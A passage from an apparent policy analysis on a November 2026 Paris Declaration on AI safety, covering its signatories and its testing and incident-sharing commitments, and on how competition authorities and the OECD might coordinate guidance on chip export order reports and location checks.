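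A rival text, the Paris Declaration of November 9, deals much more directly with AI safety. Nine governments signed it, including France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to common evaluation standards, credible independent testing and sharing information about serious incidents, including between AI companies. The declaration does not mention competition law, even though some of the companies expected to share information are rivals. No chipmaker signed, and neither did the United States, South Korea or Taiwan.

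Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom belong to both groups and could take a proposal for clause B from one to the other. But trade and foreign ministries run these negotiations, and competition authorities would still have to approve anything their laws do not already allow. Those authorities already meet at the OECD, where Taiwanese officials also take part. The OECD could help them write common guidance on order reports and location checks, though it cannot grant an exemption. With common guidance, a chipmaker that applied in Taipei, Tokyo and Brussels would be less likely to receive incompatible answers.
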